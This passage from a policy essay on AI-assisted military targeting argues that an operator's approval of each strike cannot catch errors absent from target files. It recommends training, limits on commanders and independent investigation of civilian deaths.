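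Training rules have a similar gap. A pilot must learn which objects her drone's seeker can confuse, but the directive does not require a targeting officer to learn that his software ignores the age of a record. The June memorandum does order a curriculum to train national security staff in AI's capabilities and limitations. Whether it helps will depend on details such as whether students practise on target files with hidden errors and stay in the job long enough to use what they learn.

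### What the operator's approval cannot prevent

Many proposals concentrate on the moment when an operator approves a strike. Suppose an operator receives 100 wrong targets, and only 30 of the files contain anything that would reveal the mistake. Even if he reads every file perfectly, he can reject only those 30. Another hour per file would not raise that number, but requiring analysts to attach a recent image might, because it would add information to the files.

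Requiring the operator to exercise judgment also does not let him change a deadline his superiors have set. Limiting the commander would address the cause more directly, for example by banning strikes on fixed sites near homes until two people have checked a recent image.

Approval given before the radio link fails cannot account for a bus that arrives afterwards. Only the earlier limits on time and place, or a weapon that can recognise when to break off its attack, can still prevent deaths.

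A rule requiring human approval of every target would not have stopped the drone attacks on civilians in Kherson, because the operators chose those targets deliberately. Preventing the attacks required commanders willing to ground the pilots, or prosecutors able to bring the commanders to trial.

Mistakes also recur when nobody learns from them. The files Khan obtained show that military investigators rarely visited the sites. Miller's third condition would let commanders investigate, but they would be investigating their own decisions. A state could instead require an investigator from outside the command to question survivors where possible and publish the findings by a fixed date.
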